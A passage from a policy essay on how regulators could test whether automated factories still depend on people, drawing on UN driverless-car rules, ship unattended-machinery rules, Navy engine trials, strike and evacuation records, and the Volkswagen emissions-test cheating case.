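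The easiest remedy is to log software versions and operator sessions together. Several of the companies that wrote to Markey already record every remote session, so this would add little work. If technician hours per robot hour fell from 1 to 0.05 in the week of an update, the log would show both the change and its likely cause. But a log can't stop an update, and the company that keeps it could alter it unless the regulator received copies as the work was done. Markey's inquiry suggests that companies won't hand over such figures unless the law requires it.

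Logs and reapproval would work better together. Regulators could require every robot maker to report technician hours per robot hour, and to get new approval before releasing an update expected to bring that figure below half its approved level. The large update to the pump robots would then need approval. If the manufacturer split it into ten small updates, the third would need approval because it would leave about 211 technicians on duty, less than half of the original 500.

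## How could an inspector test whether a facility depends on people?

Requiring new approval after a large software update assumes that someone can test the updated machine. The newest type-approval rules, which cover driverless cars, rely less on tests than one might expect.

### The UN rules for driverless cars

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve car designs before sale, as European Union members do. The other, a "global technical regulation," can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

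Neither version has a single pass mark. A summary of the forum's March session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the drafts depend less on strict test methods than on how a manufacturer manages safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes what a manufacturer has to do:

- Run a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures for controlling risks from development until the cars leave service.
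- Write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain.
- Test the system in simulations, on tracks and on real roads, and show how far the simulations can be trusted.
- Monitor the cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

The European Union explained in an earlier rule on automated cars that this approach is needed because driving systems are so complex that manufacturers' documents must support the tests.

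Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect within about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30 to object.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a statement that nobody reviews. British officials have since pointed out, in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching instructions for assessing them.

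### What would work for a factory

A regulator would have to approve each factory separately and inspect it again after major changes. Type approval makes sense for cars because one set of tests can cover 100,000 identical copies, but a factory is usually the only one of its kind and may have a new production line before the inspector's report is ready. Approving each model of robot would not be enough, because whether the factory needs people depends on what all its machines can do together.

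The safety case is easier to adapt. An operator could write a similar document about dependence, listing every job the factory needs, who or what does it, and how long production would last if it went undone. An inspector could then focus on the least convincing entries. But the operator would be arguing that its own machines are inadequate, so the document would need independent review even more than a car's safety case does.

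Monitoring in service may be the most useful part, because a factory keeps changing. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include whether a car had remote help and how many miles such cars have driven. A factory could similarly report its remote help and operating hours. The British officials have also suggested rules for how a car should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Testing that would be a small staff-withdrawal test, a trial that removes people and remote help to see how long a system keeps working.

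### Ordering people back

A regulator also needs penalties it is willing to use. Until April 2026, the California DMV's only formal penalty for a self-driving company that broke its rules was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. The California State Assembly names only two companies that the DMV penalized this way, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

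Under the new rules, the DMV can order a smaller fleet, a smaller operating area or shorter hours. It can also require a test driver or support worker in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it fixed the problem.

Most of these penalties could apply to a factory, and a regulator would probably use them more readily than an order to close a plant with hundreds of employees. But ordering people back would work differently in a factory than in a car. A test driver makes a car safer because the driver can brake. If a regulator ordered a factory to rehire 20 mechanics but left the repair robots in place, the factory could still run without the mechanics. To make the factory depend on the mechanics again, the order would also have to remove the robots or their repair software.

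### Engine rooms with nobody in them

Ships are a closer precedent than cars because each ship has its own certificate, which covers what happens when people leave. On many cargo ships, the engineers leave the engine room at night to sleep in their cabins, where an alarm wakes them if something goes wrong.

The International Maritime Organization's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) called for realistic tests of the fire detectors with simulated smoke or flames. SOLAS, the main safety convention for shipping, now requires a ship whose engine room is periodically unattended to be as safe as one with a staffed engine room, including while it maneuvers. Under the other conditions, quoted in DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces*, the equipment must be reliable, someone must inspect and test it regularly, and the ship must have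 documents showing that it is fit to run this way.

US Coast Guard regulations (eCFR) also require a trial: automation can replace crew only if it proves reliable during an initial trial period and stays reliable afterward. Until it has proved reliable, the ship must have enough crew to staff the engine room continuously, according to FindLaw's *Automated vessels* (2025). Before the engineers leave the room, they must complete a checklist and log it. If the power fails, the ship must restore it within 30 seconds. If the automation later proves unreliable, the owner must repair or replace it, or the Coast Guard will change the crew requirements.

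Checks continue for as long as the ship runs this way. DNV, which certifies ships, surveys the alarms and sensors every year but can't test them all in one visit, so it uses the crew's test records to choose which to test. The Netherlands Shipping Inspectorate requires the crew to test the equipment every four months. The Government of Canada's *Marine Personnel Regulations* (2023) require an inspection at least every 12 months and prohibit leaving the engine room unattended in narrow channels on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

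Roa (2024) explains in *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels* that the basic rules for these ships assume nobody will need to attend the machinery for up to 24 hours. The ships still depend on their crew to do routine maintenance, restart machines after a shutdown and pump out floodwater.

The US Navy has tested engines for much longer. Congress told it to run engines for 720 hours, or 30 days, before starting to develop large uncrewed ships. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024) states that nobody could intervene or do maintenance during the run. An engine would also fail if it developed a problem that would need maintenance during a month at sea. Six teams had succeeded by December 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program*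 (2024).

The last of these tests took place in Utah over 78 days, between June 19 and September 5, and the Navy doesn't explain what happened in the 48 days outside the 30-day run. The team may have spent them preparing. But if a team can try again after a breakdown, a success is weaker evidence of reliability. An engine that breaks down every 15 days on average has about a 14% chance of finishing a 30-day run, but about an even chance of finishing at least one of five attempts. A regulator would therefore need a record of every attempt.

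The bigger difference is that a shipowner wants to show that the engine room can run alone, while a factory owner who wanted to avoid a restriction would have to show that the factory can't. A successful run is good evidence for the shipowner's claim. One long run would disprove the factory owner's claim, but a breakdown wouldn't prove it, because the factory might have kept going on another day or if its owner had wanted it to.

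### Designing a staff-withdrawal test

No regulator seems to have emptied a factory to find out whether it needs people. A test for the sample clauses discussed earlier might go like this:

1. **Choose the date at random.** The operator and the inspector agree on a safety plan months ahead, but the operator learns the starting date only a day or two in advance and doesn't learn how long the test will last. This leaves less time to stockpile supplies or arrange a breakdown.
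2. **Seal the extra spare parts.** The inspector locks away everything beyond the normal working stock, because spares can lengthen a run without making the factory more self-sufficient. New parts then arrive at the usual rate. Without them, even a factory that did all its own repairs would eventually stop.
3. **Remove the staff and cut off remote help.** One inspector watches the gates and another watches the remote control room. Cutting every network cable would be simpler, but some robots plan their movements on distant servers, and losing the servers wouldn't show that the robots need people.
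4. **Keep a rescue crew outside.** The crew can go in to deal with a fire, a leak or an injury. The inspector then has to judge whether the factory could have coped alone.
5. **Continue until the stocks would have run out.** Otherwise the test shows only that machines can use up what people have already loaded.
6. **Apply a definition of failure set in advance.** For example, the factory might fail if it makes less than half its normal output of salable goods on two days in a row. The Navy's standard would be too strict, since a factory with 1,000 robots could have a breakdown every few hours and still meet its production targets.

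Some facilities, such as chemical plants, would be dangerous to empty of people all at once. The inspector could withdraw people from one section at a time and rely on simulations for the rest, much as the UN car rules combine several kinds of testing. The operator would then have to show that the simulations were realistic, preferably by comparing them with past breakdowns.

### A plant with ten days of stocks

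Suppose a pump factory has enough cutting tools, lubricant and filters on its shelves for ten days. Its staff normally unload new supplies and take them to the machines. The inspector withdraws everyone for 72 hours, and production continues at full speed.

The factory passed a 72-hour test, but it still had seven days of stocks left when the staff came back, so the test didn't show whether any machine could unload a truck. If none can, production would stop after ten days without staff, even if deliveries kept arriving.

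A longer test would find this out only if the inspector measured output in the right way. The table assumes that the factory runs at full speed for ten days and then stops:

| Length of test | Average output | Output on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 100% | 100% |
| 14 days | 71% | 0% |
| 20 days | 50% | 0% |
| 30 days | 33% | 0% |

If the rule required only that output average half the normal level, the factory would pass a 20-day test despite having made nothing for ten days. The law would then restrict a factory that still needed people, so the definition of failure should be based on each day's output.

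The inspector could also save time by letting supplies run down before the test. If the test began with two days of supplies left, 72 hours would be enough to see whether the machines could restock themselves, but not whether they could replace a bearing that wears out every four months.

The inspector could create some slow faults deliberately, for example by fitting worn bearings or blocking a filter. The smoke tests for ships' fire detectors work this way, and so did Meta's test of its diagnostic tool. If the machines repaired 20 out of 20 faults, chosen at random from the kinds the factory normally has, the inspector could be 95% confident that they can repair at least 86% of such faults, because machines that could repair only 86% would have about a 5% chance of repairing all 20. If "nearly all" repairs in the combined clause meant at least 95%, the machines would have to repair 59 faults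 in a row to show this with the same confidence.

### Strikes, evacuations and absences

Sometimes people leave a facility for reasons unrelated to a regulator. These events are less controlled than a planned test, but the owner has usually had less chance to arrange the result.

In August 1983, nearly 700,000 American telephone workers went on strike for about three weeks. Most calls still went through, because automatic switches connected them and managers took over for the operators, but repairs and new installations fell behind. An inspector who looked only at the calls would have missed this growing backlog, which showed that the network still depended on its staff.

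Strikes and lockouts often remove only some of a facility's workers. In 2021 ExxonMobil locked about 650 workers out of its site in Beaumont, Texas, during a labor dispute that lasted about ten months. Supervisors and replacement workers kept the refinery running, so the lockout was poor evidence that it could run without people.

Evacuations remove nearly everyone from a facility, but operators often shut the equipment down first. Before Hurricane Ida in 2021, oil companies evacuated about half of the staffed platforms in the Gulf of Mexico and stopped more than 90% of the Gulf's oil production. These figures don't show how long the platforms could have run without people, because the companies shut them down as a precaution.

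Absences during the COVID-19 pandemic give clearer evidence about facilities where people work by hand. In the spring of 2020, outbreaks closed or slowed many American meatpacking plants, and at the worst point the number of cattle and hogs slaughtered was more than a third lower than a year earlier. Some of the closures were also meant to stop infections, so the drop partly reflects decisions to close, not only a shortage of workers.

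Small disruptions can also reveal dependence on people. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, as the California State Assembly notes. Although the cars could drive across a city, they needed someone to remove the cone.

A regulator could collect this evidence cheaply by requiring a short report after every strike, evacuation or outbreak. The report would list how many people stayed, including managers, and each day's output and repair backlog. Such events are too rare to replace planned tests. An owner who knew the regulator would read the report might also stop production sooner than necessary.

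### Making a plant fail on purpose

An owner can easily fail a staff-withdrawal test on purpose. A mechanic could leave one connector loose on the way out, and the factory would stop an hour later from what looked like an ordinary fault.

A facility's software could detect a test and automatically change how the facility runs. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The cars limited their pollution during the test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A factory's software would have even clearer signs of a test, since the badge readers would show an empty building and the remote operators would stop communicating.

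Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover Volkswagen's cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. An inspector could similarly compare a factory's test with its normal weeks. Suppose a factory's records show that a production line stops about once every five days for a fault that a person has to fix. A 15-day test should then produce about three such stops. If it produced 12, the probability of at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 14,000.

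This would be a good reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating. Machines may honestly break down more often when nobody cleans or adjusts them. An owner could also make the two sets of figures match by exaggerating the need for people all year, so the inspector would have to check the normal records against other evidence:

| Record | What it can show | How an owner could distort it |
|---|---|---|
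| Payroll | How many people the owner pays | Pay people who do nothing useful |
| Access logs | Who was near a machine when it restarted | Keep people in the building all night |
| Parts orders | How many parts the factory uses | Order parts it doesn't need |
| Network traffic | When remote operators may have been helping | Send meaningless video to a control center |

Each record is fairly weak evidence by itself, but the combination is harder to fake. Suppose a machine stops at 3:00 a.m. and restarts at 3:40 with a new bearing. If the access log shows nobody in the hall and no data went to the remote control room, the inspector can conclude, without emptying the factory, that a robot almost certainly replaced the bearing.

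To hide such repairs, the owner would have to send a person to each one or leave them all until morning. Either would cost money every week, whereas loosening a connector on the day of the test would not. But an owner facing a ban might think this worth paying for, and an automated factory could probably afford to employ some mechanics it didn't need.

The regulator should get as many of these records as possible from someone other than the owner, such as tax offices, parts suppliers and network companies, because an owner may withhold damaging evidence. According to the California State Assembly, one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, and the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused the video before it showed the dragging.

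After a failed test, outside engineers could also try to keep the factory running using only its own machines. If they succeeded, the owner's explanation would look doubtful. If they failed, it might only mean that they didn't know the factory well enough.

### Proof, cost and trade secrets

The American rule for ships puts the burden of proof on the owner, who benefits from a smaller crew. Under a restriction on self-sufficient factories, an owner would benefit from showing that a factory needs people, so the same principle supports the earlier suggestion to presume against the operator.

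If the factory kept running after its stocks should have run out, the regulator could treat it as independent for at least that long. But if it stopped, the owner would still have to show that the available machines couldn't have restarted it.

Testing would also be expensive. If the pump factory made $1 million worth of pumps a day, a 15-day test that used up its stocks on the tenth day would cost it $5 million in lost output, plus the wages of staff who had to stay away. A 72-hour test that started with two days of stocks would cost it about $1 million in lost output. The regulator could reduce the cost by reviewing every factory's records and sending staff home only where machines appeared from the records to be doing most of the repairs. A data center might lose little during a test, while a chip plant could lose weeks of half-finished work if one machine stopped at the wrong moment.

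Owners would reasonably worry about trade secrets, because repair records show how well a process works. Inspectors could read the records on site, take away only their conclusions, and agree not to work for competitors for a few years. Suppliers may be harder to deal with. When British officials considered approving driving systems separately from cars, they listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the likely difficulties. A factory owner might be unable to explain why a robot failed if its manufacturer kept the software secret.

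A staff-withdrawal test would also show the owner which human jobs the machines can't yet do. The Navy says the developers of the engine tested in Utah will use what they learned to make later models more reliable. A factory owner could learn from a failed test in the same way, and might need far fewer people a year later. A finding that a factory depends on people should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps 12 months as with ship inspections, and sooner if the factory gets new repair machines or software.
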